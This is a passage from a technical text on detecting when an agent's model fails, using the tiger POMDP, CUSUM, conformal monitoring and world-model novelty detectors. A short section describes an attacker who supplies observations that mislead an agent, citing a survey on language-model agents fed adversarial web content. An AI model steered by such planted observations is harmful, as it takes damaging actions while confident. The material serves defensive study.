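The allowance k makes the score tend to fall while the model is right. Resetting negative scores to zero keeps a long period of good fit from pushing the score far below zero, which would delay detection if the model later stopped fitting.

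In the tiger problem, the agent hears growls in pairs and opens a door once both growls in a pair come from the same side. Under the model, the first growl in each pair is equally likely to come from either side, so it never changes the score. If k is 0.18 times the standard deviation of the surprise under the model, a second growl from the same side lowers the score by 0.36, and one from the opposite side raises it by 0.71. With one tiger, the growls come from opposite sides in 25.5% of pairs, and the score usually stays close to zero. With a tiger behind each door, that share rises to 50% and the score climbs.

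The designer sets h by deciding how often a false alarm is acceptable.

| Threshold h, in nats | Average rounds before a false alarm, with one tiger | Average doors opened before an alarm, with two tigers in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 72 | 7 |
| 4.3 | 250 | 11 |
| 5.7 | 760 | 15 |
| 8.6 | 5,900 | 23 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest makes false alarms about 80 times rarer, while the agent opens only about three times as many doors before the alarm. This favourable trade-off is the main advantage of a running test. Still, with a threshold of 5.7, the agent opens 15 doors on average before the alarm and loses 100 points each time.

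The alarm does not identify the cause. The empty room and two tigers both set it off. Rain that lowers listening accuracy to 0.65 makes 45.5% of pairs opposed, so it also sets off the alarm, but a little later.

A single bark can set off the alarm. If the model gives a bark a probability of 0.001 in both states, hearing one leaves the belief unchanged, but its surprise of 6.9 nats is enough to push the score past the alarm threshold of 5.7. With a probability of 0.01, the surprise would be 4.6 nats, and one bark would usually not be enough. The test's sensitivity to a bark therefore depends on the small probability the designer chose to avoid a zero.

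### The catch-all state

A designer can also make the agent's belief include the possibility that the model is incomplete by adding a catch-all state, which stands for everything the model's other states leave out. Because no real situation defines this state, the designer has to invent its probabilities and rewards. Suppose it has a prior probability of 0.01, produces growls from either side with equal probability, and gives a reward of −100 for opening either door.

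After two growls from the left, the probability of the catch-all state falls from 1% to 0.7%. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, while the two listed states together have a weight of 0.99 × 0.3725 = 0.369. The factor 0.3725 is the average of 0.7225 and 0.0225, the probabilities of hearing two growls from the left when the tiger is on the left and when it is on the right. If the agent instead hears left, right, left, left, the probability of the catch-all state rises from 1% to 1.3%.

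Each further pair of opposed growls multiplies the odds of the catch-all state by 0.25 / 0.1275, or about 1.96.

| Growls heard | Probability of the catch-all state | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the left | 0.7% | 6.0 |
| One opposed pair, then two from the left | 1.3% | 5.3 |
| Two opposed pairs, then two from the left | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| Three opposed pairs, then two from the left | 4.9% | 1.5 |
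| Four opposed pairs, then two from the left | 9.1% | −3.0 |

When growls from one side lead by two, opening a door is no longer worthwhile once the probability of the catch-all state exceeds about 6%. With a prior of 1%, reaching that level takes four opposed pairs, and only one in 16 rounds with two tigers begins with four such pairs. Even then, one more growl from the leading side would lower the probability to 5.7% and make opening worthwhile again. The catch-all state therefore prevents very few of the agent's mistakes.

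The prior would have to be near 9% for the agent to hesitate after two agreeing growls. Suppose the designer sets it at 10%, and the agent opens a door as soon as the expected reward is positive. The agent then always waits for a lead of at least three. By the discounted measure used earlier for worst-case planning, it gives up roughly 3 of the 19.4 points it could earn in ordinary rounds, but it avoids opening a door in about half of the rounds with two tigers. It also listens longer in the empty room, where either door would have given it 10 points.

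Adding a catch-all state is a Bayesian form of the surprise test. Each growl raises the log odds of that state by the growl's surprise under the listed states minus 0.69, its surprise under the catch-all state. The test differs from CUSUM mainly in what happens between rounds. Evidence from earlier rounds is lost if the probability of the catch-all state returns to 1% at the start of each round. If the probability carries over instead, an agent that faces two tigers in every round will stop after roughly eight rounds.

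But the catch-all state's probability, if carried over between rounds, also shrinks while the model is right. After 1,000 ordinary pairs, it would take over 900 pairs from two tigers to return the state's odds to their starting value. The designer can prevent this by adding a small probability of moving into the catch-all state before each round, which acts like CUSUM's reset to zero. The infinite POMDP, a model that can add states during use, also reserves some probability for situations it has not met.

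A catch-all state also lets the agent interpret a bark. If a bark has a probability of 0.1 in the catch-all state and 0.001 in each listed state, a single bark raises the probability of the catch-all state from 1% to about 50%. This result depends entirely on numbers that the designer made up.

### Detectors for learned models

An agent that works from camera images may use a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the agent will observe after each action. Most world models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and make their predictions in that form. The agent has no table in which to look up a predictive probability, so detectors for these models look for other signs that a prediction has failed.

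*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early standard method and a set of tests for it. The method uses a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which predicts a range of possible values for each sensor reading from past observations. It averages the distance between the real readings and the predictions of five such networks, then applies a CUSUM test to the average.

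Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Partway through each run, they introduced a sensor fault or a physical change, such as wind or different gravity, that was mild enough not to make the agent crash at once. RIQN raised an alarm about 3 to 7 steps after the change on average, but it also raised alarms on 7–17% of normal steps. The short delays are therefore weak evidence of good detection, since an alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would follow any change within about 10 steps on average. Danesh and Fern wrote that false-alarm rates would have to be orders of magnitude lower for practical use.

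In the tests, the best prediction length also depended on the fault. Predicting one step ahead worked best for most sudden sensor faults. For a sensor that slowly drifted, predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead worked better, because the error had time to grow. Changes in the physics were harder to detect than sensor faults, although they usually reduced the agent's reward more.

Many later detectors dropped the running test and judged each step's score on its own. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticised such methods for not using the full history and pointed to CUSUM as an established alternative.

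### Comparing predictions with and without the new observation

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, propose a test that needs no threshold set by hand. At each step, the world model estimates the latent state under four conditions:

- from both the history and the new image
- from the history alone
- from the new image alone
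- from neither

The test measures how far the estimate from both sources diverges from each of the others, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. It raises an alarm when:

D(both ‖ history alone) > D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image alone)

The left side measures how much the new image changes what the model predicted from the history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate by using the image alone than by using nothing. In familiar surroundings, a trained model predicts well from the history, so the left side is small. An unfamiliar image increases the left side and can also reduce the right side, because the model interprets the image poorly.

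The left side is called Bayesian surprise, which differs from the surprise used in the running test. A bark that is equally improbable in both of the tiger's positions has a surprise of 6.9 nats but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it does not change the belief. The new test works only if an unfamiliar image moves the latent state away from its predicted value.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, four Atari games and several simulated robots controlled from images. They compared it with RIQN and with their own reconstruction-error test. This test predicts the latent state with and without the new observation, turns both predictions back into images, and raises an alarm if the pixels differ too much. They tuned the settings of both comparison methods for each task.

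| Change | Delay of the new test, in steps | Delay of reconstruction error | Delay of RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Seaquest: enemies disabled | 0.2 | 112 | 45 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 53 | 23 | 348 |
| Pole on a cart: low damping | 20 | 111 | 5 |
| Four-legged robot: high damping | 113 | 53 | 103 |

The new test had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less in every task. The rate for reconstruction error was 4% or less. RIQN's rate averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots, which helps explain why it sometimes detected changes faster. The new test detected many visible changes almost immediately but was slow to detect altered physics. When the four-legged robot's damping was changed, the test's scores separated normal from changed steps barely better than chance.

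The developers of the new test made the comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. The method also depends on the kind of world model. With a transformer-based model, the delay for invisible cars rose to 8 steps. Models that generate images directly have no latent state to compare, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used reconstruction error for those.

The test can also raise an alarm when the world has not changed. In the grid world, an agent that had learned to walk through a door from left to right had hardly ever seen the door from the other side. When the agent turned round, the test raised an alarm. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy from 49% to 91%. Such an alarm does correctly show that the model was trained on too little experience of the situation.

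### An independent comparison

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon landing. They trained the detectors on 30 normal flights and tested each kind of fault in 20 flights. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faulty step than to a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

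| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble dynamics model | Distance to the closest of several predicted next states | 0.87 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Change in statistics such as averages and slopes over a short period | 0.84 | 49 |
| Density estimate | How rare the reading was in normal flights | 0.73 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variation between the predictions of several models | 0.72 | 132 |
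| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.71 | 130 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a normal average | 0.50 | 146 |

The ensemble dynamics model distinguished faulty steps from normal ones best, but was one of the slowest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score among the normal steps held out for calibration, and few faulty steps exceeded it. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also have triggered an alarm on 38% of normal ones.

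CUSUM did no better than guessing because of the quantity it accumulated, so its result does not contradict the case for running tests. Its score, like those of several other detectors, tended to rise late in a flight even when nothing was wrong. The test in the tiger problem subtracts an expected value that is recalculated from the current belief at each step, whereas CUSUM in this benchmark used a fixed reference. A lander's normal readings change as it descends, so comparing them with a fixed reference can make a normal descent look like a fault.

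The results also depended heavily on the fault. The best detector for each task scored above 0.99 for noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings. The best score was 0.70 for delayed readings and 0.64 for a fault that appeared only when the main engine fired. For a stuck actuator, which is similar to the fault missing from the digital twin's list, the best score was 0.92 and the alarm came after 45 steps. These detectors received the lander's readings directly, so a POMDP that receives only one of four labels would have much less information for detecting a fault.

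Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a demonstration of their software in one environment, and it leaves out the test by Zollicoffer and colleagues. There is therefore no good evidence that any one detector is best overall.

### Thresholds from held-out data

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct. The designer keeps some normal runs out of training, calculates a score for each, and uses the ranking of these scores to set the threshold. With 99 held-out runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new run comes from the same source as the held-out runs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

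This guarantee applies to one new run. For continuous monitoring, conformal martingales rank each new score among the earlier ones and use the ranks to place imaginary bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, starting with a capital of 1. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the capital is unlikely to grow much. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α (*Deceptive Risk Minimization*, 2025). For example, a threshold of 100 limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole stream to 1% (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026).

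That guarantee is stronger than one on the average time between false alarms, but it makes late changes harder to detect, because the bettor can lose most of its capital during a long normal period, just as the carried-over catch-all state lost its probability. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shortens the delay by starting a new bettor at every step and combining the bettors' results. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares new data with a fixed set of reference data, so that changed data cannot gradually become part of what counts as normal. Its method also restarts its bets, has no settings to tune, and has a proven limit on the delay for changes it can detect. In the paper's experiments, the delay depended much less on when the change occurred than with earlier methods.

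These guarantees require normal data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent's observations are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on earlier states and on the agent's actions. One solution is to give each complete run a single score. In the tiger problem, where ordinary rounds are independent of one another, this score could be the total excess surprise in a round.

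A change in the agent's behaviour can also invalidate the threshold. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) warns that the guarantee may not hold once a new policy leads the agent to different states. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) considers it unrealistic to assume that conditions during use will match those in training, or differ only within a known limit. It therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the data during use.

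### Keeping a planner near what its model knows

An agent can also use the same scores when planning, before anything goes wrong. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome can choose actions whose consequences the world model predicts badly, because some of the model's errors make outcomes look better than they are.

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), Jing and Boularias penalized plans that led to unfamiliar predicted states. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same data as the world model, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner adds the reconstruction error of each predicted state, multiplied by a weight, to the plan's cost.

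In the tests, a simulated robot arm had to arrange small particles, a rope and a cloth to match a picture. The penalty reduced the remaining distance from the target arrangement by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. However, each figure is an average over only five scenes and uses the penalty weight that gave the best result for that task. With a different weight, the particles ended up further from the target than without the penalty.

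In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) treat unfamiliar states as failures to avoid. Several networks predict the next latent state after an action, and greater disagreement among them indicates a less reliable prediction. Seo and colleagues set a limit on this disagreement by conformal prediction, using complete held-out runs. A safety filter then checks each proposed action and overrides any that could lead to a known failure or to a state where disagreement exceeds the limit.

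In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter for known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The full filter halved the failures compared with no filter, but it overrode the robot's actions on 38% of steps, while the filter for known failures only did so on 7%. A version that did not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of trials, but ran out of time in 28%. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower collapsed less often with the full filter than with the one for known failures.

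The filter does not guarantee safety. It assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears during operation. Its networks can also make the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement then stays low.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) combines a warning threshold with worst-case planning. Its method measures the divergence between latent states estimated with and without the new observation, which is the Bayesian surprise used in the test by Zollicoffer and colleagues. It uses held-out data to estimate how large this divergence normally gets, then plans for the worst prediction within that distance. A separate conformal threshold marks latent states as unfamiliar. This threshold limits how often the agent rejects a familiar state, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar states the agent catches,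 because the designer has no examples of them to calibrate with.

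## Which failures go unnoticed, or are noticed too late?

A test on observations cannot detect a failure that leaves the observations unchanged. For example, two tigers that growl equally often sound exactly like one tiger heard with an accuracy of 0.5. The surprise test can detect the second tiger only because it compares the growls with a fixed accuracy of 0.85. If the agent has learned an accuracy of 0.5, its model matches the two tigers' growls, and the test cannot detect the second tiger.

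### Different worlds, same observations

Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that more data does not help an agent choose between two candidate models if both assign the same probability to every history its policy can produce. The odds between the models stay at their starting value, which looks to the agent the same as slow learning. The proof covers processes in which the next observation depends on the past through a finite memory.

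An agent may also fail to tell two models apart even if it visits every state. In one of their examples, two models describe a maze in which an agent can wait or run. Waiting produces a coin toss in both models. Running shows the agent its first observation again in one model and produces a coin toss in the other. An agent that always waits therefore can't tell the models apart, even if it reaches every state of both over many attempts.

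*Learning to Test* (2026) gives a similar result for tests of whether a system will stay stable. A safe system and an unsafe one can behave identically under all the conditions that the baseline data cover, but differently under the conditions they meet in use. If a test based on these data raises a false alarm for the safe system 5% of the time, it detects the unsafe one at most 5% of the time.

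Sometimes a test can detect a change but not whether it matters. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that keep adjusting their alarm threshold to recent unlabelled data. Their scores may rise because familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly or because unfamiliar inputs have joined them. The paper constructs a case in which both causes produce identical data, so any rule that uses only those data must choose the same threshold for both.

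### Experiments that separate the worlds

A different action can distinguish two models that predict the same observations under the current policy. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The planner's records cannot show whether delays persist into the next period, but one shipment sent on the route right after a late delivery would test this. Given two models and a policy, their program searches the pairs of states that the models can reach together, looking for an action that would produce different observations. Its results matched an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

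The experiment that separates the two models may take several steps. In two of the four simulated environments, no single action was informative, so choosing one action at a time for its immediate information could miss the experiment entirely. Somebody also has to supply both models, because the program can't generate a model with a second tiger if nobody has thought of one.

In the original tiger problem, the agent can tell whether there are two tigers, or one tiger and useless hearing, only by opening a door. This loses 100 points every time if there are two tigers and half the time if there is one. Five losses in a row favour two tigers by 32 to 1, but by then the agent has lost 500 points.

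A second kind of sensor would make these failures easier to detect. Suppose each door has a heat sensor that is correct 90% of the time, and the two sensors err independently. With two tigers, both sensors read warm with probability 0.81. With one tiger, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, however bad the agent's hearing is. If both sensors read warm twice in a row, the evidence favours two tigers over one by 81 to 1. The sensors also identify the empty room, where both usually read cold.

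The readings still have to reach a program whose model allows for a second tiger. If the POMDP includes only one tiger, warm readings from both doors leave the belief unchanged, as a bark did, and the only sign of anything unusual is a surprise of 2.4 nats.

### The strongest evidence is the accident

With the accuracy fixed at 0.85, the growls do contain evidence of a second tiger, but it builds up slowly. The evidence in an observation is the logarithm of its probability with two tigers divided by its probability under the model. For an agent that opens a door at a lead of two, the calculation goes as follows:

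1. When the growls are level, the model and the two tigers both give each side a probability of 0.5, so the next growl carries no evidence.
2. When one side leads by one, the model gives that side a probability of 0.745 and the other side 0.255. With two tigers, each has a probability of 0.5.
3. A growl from the leading side therefore carries ln(0.5 / 0.745) = −0.40 nats, and one from the other side carries ln(0.5 / 0.255) = +0.67 nats. Two tigers produce these equally often, so the average is 0.14 nats.
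4. A round with two tigers has four growls on average. Two of them come when one side leads by one, which gives about 0.27 nats per round.
5. Odds of 20 to 1 need ln 20 = 3.0 nats, or about 11 rounds of growls.
6. When the agent opens the door, the model gives a probability of 0.030 to finding a tiger there. With two tigers, the probability is 1. The loss therefore carries ln(1 / 0.030) = 3.5 nats.

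One accident provides about 13 times as much evidence as the growls that led to it. Half of all rounds with two tigers end after two growls, and those growls count slightly against a second tiger. The growls within a round reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a second tiger only if the first five pairs are all opposed, which happens in one round in 32.

The agent can use the 3.5 nats from the accident only if the designer has added rewards to its observations.

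Waiting for a larger lead gives a test more to work with.

| Lead required | Average growls with two tigers | Average evidence in the growls, in nats | Evidence in the loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.8 | 8.7 |

With a lead of five, the growls alone exceed 3.0 nats on average before the agent opens a door. In ordinary rounds, this extra listening lowers the average reward by a little over one point. The delay helps only if a test is running and can stop the agent.

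### Unfamiliar data that look more probable

The surprise test assumes that the model will find unfamiliar observations less probable than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this assumption can fail badly. They trained generative models, neural networks that learn the probability distribution of their training data, on one set of images and tested them on another. The figures below give the average surprise of one model, Glow, in bits divided by the number of values in an image.

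| Training images | Surprise at new images of the same kind | Surprise at images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 for SVHN, photographs of house numbers |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 for MNIST, handwritten digits |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned much higher probability to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest surprise, at 0.59. Two other types of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five copies of Glow did not change it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

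Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this mainly to variance. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the pixel values of the house numbers vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution the model learned. Making images greyer reduced their variance and also raised their likelihood.

A broken microphone that always reports a growl from the left can have the same effect in the tiger problem. The agent hears two growls from the left in every round, opens the right door, and finds the tiger there half the time, for an average reward of −47 per round. The running test never raises an alarm, because each pair of agreeing growls lowers its score.

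Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that covers both cases. Let P be the distribution of familiar data, Q that of unfamiliar data and M the model. H stands for entropy, the average surprise of data under their own distribution. The average log probability that M gives to familiar data, minus the average it gives to unfamiliar data, is:

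D(Q ‖ M) − D(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

A detector that flags improbable inputs needs D(Q ‖ M) + H(Q) − D(P ‖ M) − H(P) to be positive, where M is the model's predicted distribution, P is the distribution of real growls, and Q is the distribution of the broken microphone's output. If the agent already knows that the tiger is on the left, D(Q ‖ M) is 0.16 and H(P) is 0.42. D(P ‖ M) is zero because the model is correct for real growls, and H(Q) is zero because the broken microphone's output never varies. The total is −0.26, so the model gives the broken microphone's output a higher average log-probability than real growls.

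Kim and Yoon cite two papers from 2021 showing that the problem can arise even when a model has learned the familiar distribution perfectly, as in the microphone example. Other explanations attribute the problem to the design of particular networks, in which case a better network might solve it.

One remedy is to treat unusually low surprise as suspicious too. Suppose the broken microphone produces agreeing growls ten rounds in a row. With a working microphone and one tiger, this would happen about 5% of the time. A test that also recorded the side would find that all the growls came from the left, which has a probability of about 1 in 19,000. Surprise alone can't reveal this, because it has the same value for two growls from the left as for two from the right. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, unless a single score nearly determines the input,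 different distributions can produce identical scores, and a test that uses only the score can't separate them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the approach itself is flawed, because the chance that an input comes from an unfamiliar distribution depends on its probability under both the familiar distribution and the unfamiliar one, and nobody knows the latter. In the paper's experiments, a model of image features detected unfamiliar data better when it was deliberately made to fit familiar data worse. Among generative models of different sizes, those that fitted best were not consistently the best detectors.

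Li and colleagues also criticise detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because it has learned only what distinguishes the two. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar images in the test, a weakness the catch-all state shares.

Kim and Yoon's remedy compares each input with stored familiar images and adds random noise, which makes the input less probable under the model. Inputs that resemble the stored images less get more noise. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets, with familiar images more probable than unfamiliar ones. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the model only the noise, so most of the information came from the comparison. The comparison relies on a separate network trained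 on a large outside collection of images, so it uses information that the generative model lacks.

The problem remains open for images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists it as a limit on likelihood-based detection, and tests batches of inputs instead of single inputs. The problem may matter less for tabular data, where it is rare according to the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

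### When a detector can be learned at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to ask whether any method could learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. They prove that no method can do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The main obstacle is overlap, when the same input can come from either distribution. They also find that detection can be impossible without overlap, because many different boundaries fit the same familiar data.

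Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, but show that detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance also separates them. It is also learnable if the probability density of either kind of input changes smoothly enough. However, the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

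A bark meets the favourable conditions because it is always distinct from a growl, and an agent with a finite list of sounds can flag any sound it has never heard. Two tigers do not meet them, because every sequence of growls they produce could also come from one tiger. A detector therefore cannot classify every sequence correctly and has to rely on differences in frequency, which take time to appear.

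### Observations chosen by an attacker

Two real tigers produce too many opposed pairs of growls, but an opponent with a loudspeaker can avoid this. Suppose the only tiger is on the left, and the opponent controls everything the agent hears. The opponent plays opposed pairs 25.5% of the time, as the model predicts, and otherwise plays two growls from the right. After two growls from the right, the agent is 97% sure that the tiger is there and opens the left door. If the opponent favours the side without the tiger in every round, the growls match the model exactly. The agent then opens the tiger's door every time instead of 3% of the time, and no test on the growls can detect the attack.

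*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of security for AI agents, describes this kind of attack in terms of a POMDP. The agents it covers use language models to operate software, and their observations include web pages and the output of other programs. An attacker supplies observations that push the agent's belief as far as possible from the correct one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This leads the agent to take a harmful action while it remains confident. Mostafavi calls this adversarial belief divergence.

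This is a definition, and the survey does not measure how often such attacks succeed. Its formula also implies that a large divergence always changes the best action, but the earlier case of two tigers behind the same door is a counterexample.

An attacker rarely controls everything, so adding a second kind of sensor can help. In the tiger problem, if the agent also had heat sensors, an attacker who faked the growls would have to fake matching heat readings. But if the attacker can choose those readings too, the heat sensors add no protection.

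### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a test that works may raise too many false alarms to be worth acting on. Li and colleagues measured uncertainty-based detectors on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, which means a false alarm on the other 5%. On average, the detectors caught less than 40% of unfamiliar images.

Suppose a detector with these rates gives its verdict before each round of the tiger problem, and one round in 1,000 has two tigers. The agent skips a round whenever there is an alarm. Over 100,000 rounds:

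| | Two tigers | One tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 40 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 60 | 94,905 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. With each false alarm, the agent misses the 4 points it earns in an ordinary round, and these losses total about 20,000 points. Each real alarm saves 104 points, about 4,200 in total, so the agent would do better to ignore the detector. Even a detector that caught all 100 rounds with two tigers would save only 10,400 points, less than the agent would lose at this rate of false alarms.

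Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases. If the detector still caught 40 rounds, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for the alarms to break even. At the original threshold, they would break even if the agent lost about 500 points, instead of 104, in a round with two tigers. If opening the wrong door could kill someone, a designer might well accept 125 false alarms for each real one, but would still have to plan for the 60 rounds the detector misses.

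## Can the model gain new states and observations while it is in use?

An alarm does not change the model's lists of states and observations. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard too many growls from opposite sides can still explain them only with the states "left" and "right". To represent a second tiger, it needs another state, with its own transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. Several methods let an agent add states or observations during use, and they differ mainly in what the designer still has to supply.

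### A prior over unlimited states

The infinite POMDP, which Doshi-Velez, in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2009), introduced, assumes that the world has infinitely many states and that the agent will visit only some of them. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP leaves the entries of the tables open but fixes the number of states. Here the number is open too, so the agent needs a prior that covers models of every size. The construction goes as follows:

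1. Break a stick of length 1 into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is a random fraction v₁ of the stick, the second is a random fraction v₂ of what is left, and so on. The length of piece s is v_s × (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − v_{s−1}), and it gives the general popularity of state s as a destination.
2. For every state and action, draw a row of transition probabilities that varies around these popularities. A parameter α sets how closely each row follows them.
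3. For every state and action, draw the probabilities of the observations from one prior and the probabilities of the rewards from another.

A second parameter, λ, sets how fast the pieces shrink. With λ = 1, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first five make up about 97% of the stick. With λ = 4, the first five make up about 67%, so the agent expects to keep meeting new states for longer. In both cases the prior favours worlds where the agent spends most of its time in a few familiar states.

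The model allows infinitely many states, which no computer can store individually. The agent has no data that distinguish one unvisited state from another, so the model describes each visited state separately and represents all the others with a single catch-all state. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues (2012) set the probability of moving into the catch-all state to the probability not assigned to visited states, and set its observation probabilities and rewards to their averages under the prior. They call this a heuristic, because the correct calculation, averaging over all the unvisited states, is too slow.

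The leftover probability shrinks with experience but never reaches zero. Suppose the prior for one state and action has a total weight of 1, of which 0.1 belongs to unvisited states. After 99 recorded moves to familiar states, the probability that the next move leads to an unvisited state is 0.1 / 100, or 0.001.

### How a new state enters the model

Since the states are hidden, the agent doesn't know which ones it has visited, or even how many. So it keeps a sample of possible models, ten in the experiments, each with its own belief over its own states. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had given the observation. If one model had given a growl a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, the first model's weight grows tenfold relative to the second's.

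Reweighting can't add a state that none of the ten models contains. From time to time the agent therefore draws a fresh set of models from the whole recorded history, by a method called beam sampling:

1. Draw a random cut-off for each past time step and ignore any transition less probable than the cut-off. This leaves a finite number of states to consider.
2. Draw a complete sequence of hidden states that could have produced the recorded observations and rewards.
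3. Count the transitions, observations and rewards along that sequence, and use the counts to draw new tables.
4. Repeat many times, then keep the resulting models.

The model gains a new state when step 2 assigns part of the history to a state that the previous tables didn't use. This is more likely when the existing states explain that part badly. A state can also disappear if a later sequence explains the same data without it.

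The 2009 program drew new models between episodes, and the 2012 version did so every 100 interactions after an initial 250. Neither used an alarm to trigger a draw, so even if every model in the sample gives the recent observations a low probability, the agent keeps planning with those models until the next draw.

### Two tigers behind the familiar doors

Doshi-Velez used a three-door variant of the tiger problem to test how well this works when the world changes. One door hides a reward of 10 and the other two hide tigers. Listening identifies the quiet door correctly with probability 0.85. The reward was supposed to be behind door 3 with probability 0.2, but Doshi-Velez kept it behind door 1 or door 2 for the first 100 episodes. The agent learned never to open door 3.

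From then on, the reward could be behind any door. When it is behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 both hide tigers, so an agent that opens only those two doors loses 100 points whichever it picks. This is close to the situation the two-door agent can't represent. If the reward is behind door 3 in a fifth of episodes, an agent limited to doors 1 and 2 earns about 22 points less per episode than before. The learning agent's rewards fell, then recovered as it learned about the new situation.

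Doshi-Velez and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, making the change after 750 interactions. The rewards again dipped briefly, and the number of states in the agent's models rose after the change.

The experiment shows that a model can grow in response to a missing state, but the case was easy for two reasons. Listening could indicate that door 3 was the quiet one, so the new state produced an observation that the agent had seldom or never had reason to trust before. In the two-door problem, a second tiger produces no such clue. The agent could also learn from its losses, because opening a tiger's door only lowered its score and the next episode began as usual.

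### Distinctions that the data do not yet support

The infinite POMDP adds states when they are needed to predict what it has recorded. In one test, the agent walked along a corridor that split into identical upper and lower branches. It reached the best possible performance without inferring separate states for the two branches. In a plain corridor of six positions, it at first treated the whole middle as one state and separated the positions only once it had learned how many steps the walk took.

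On standard problems, Doshi-Velez then compared the method with an agent that used the same kind of sampling but knew the true number of states. Both learned for 200 episodes.

| Problem | True number of states | Average number inferred | Reward, infinite POMDP | Reward, true number known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
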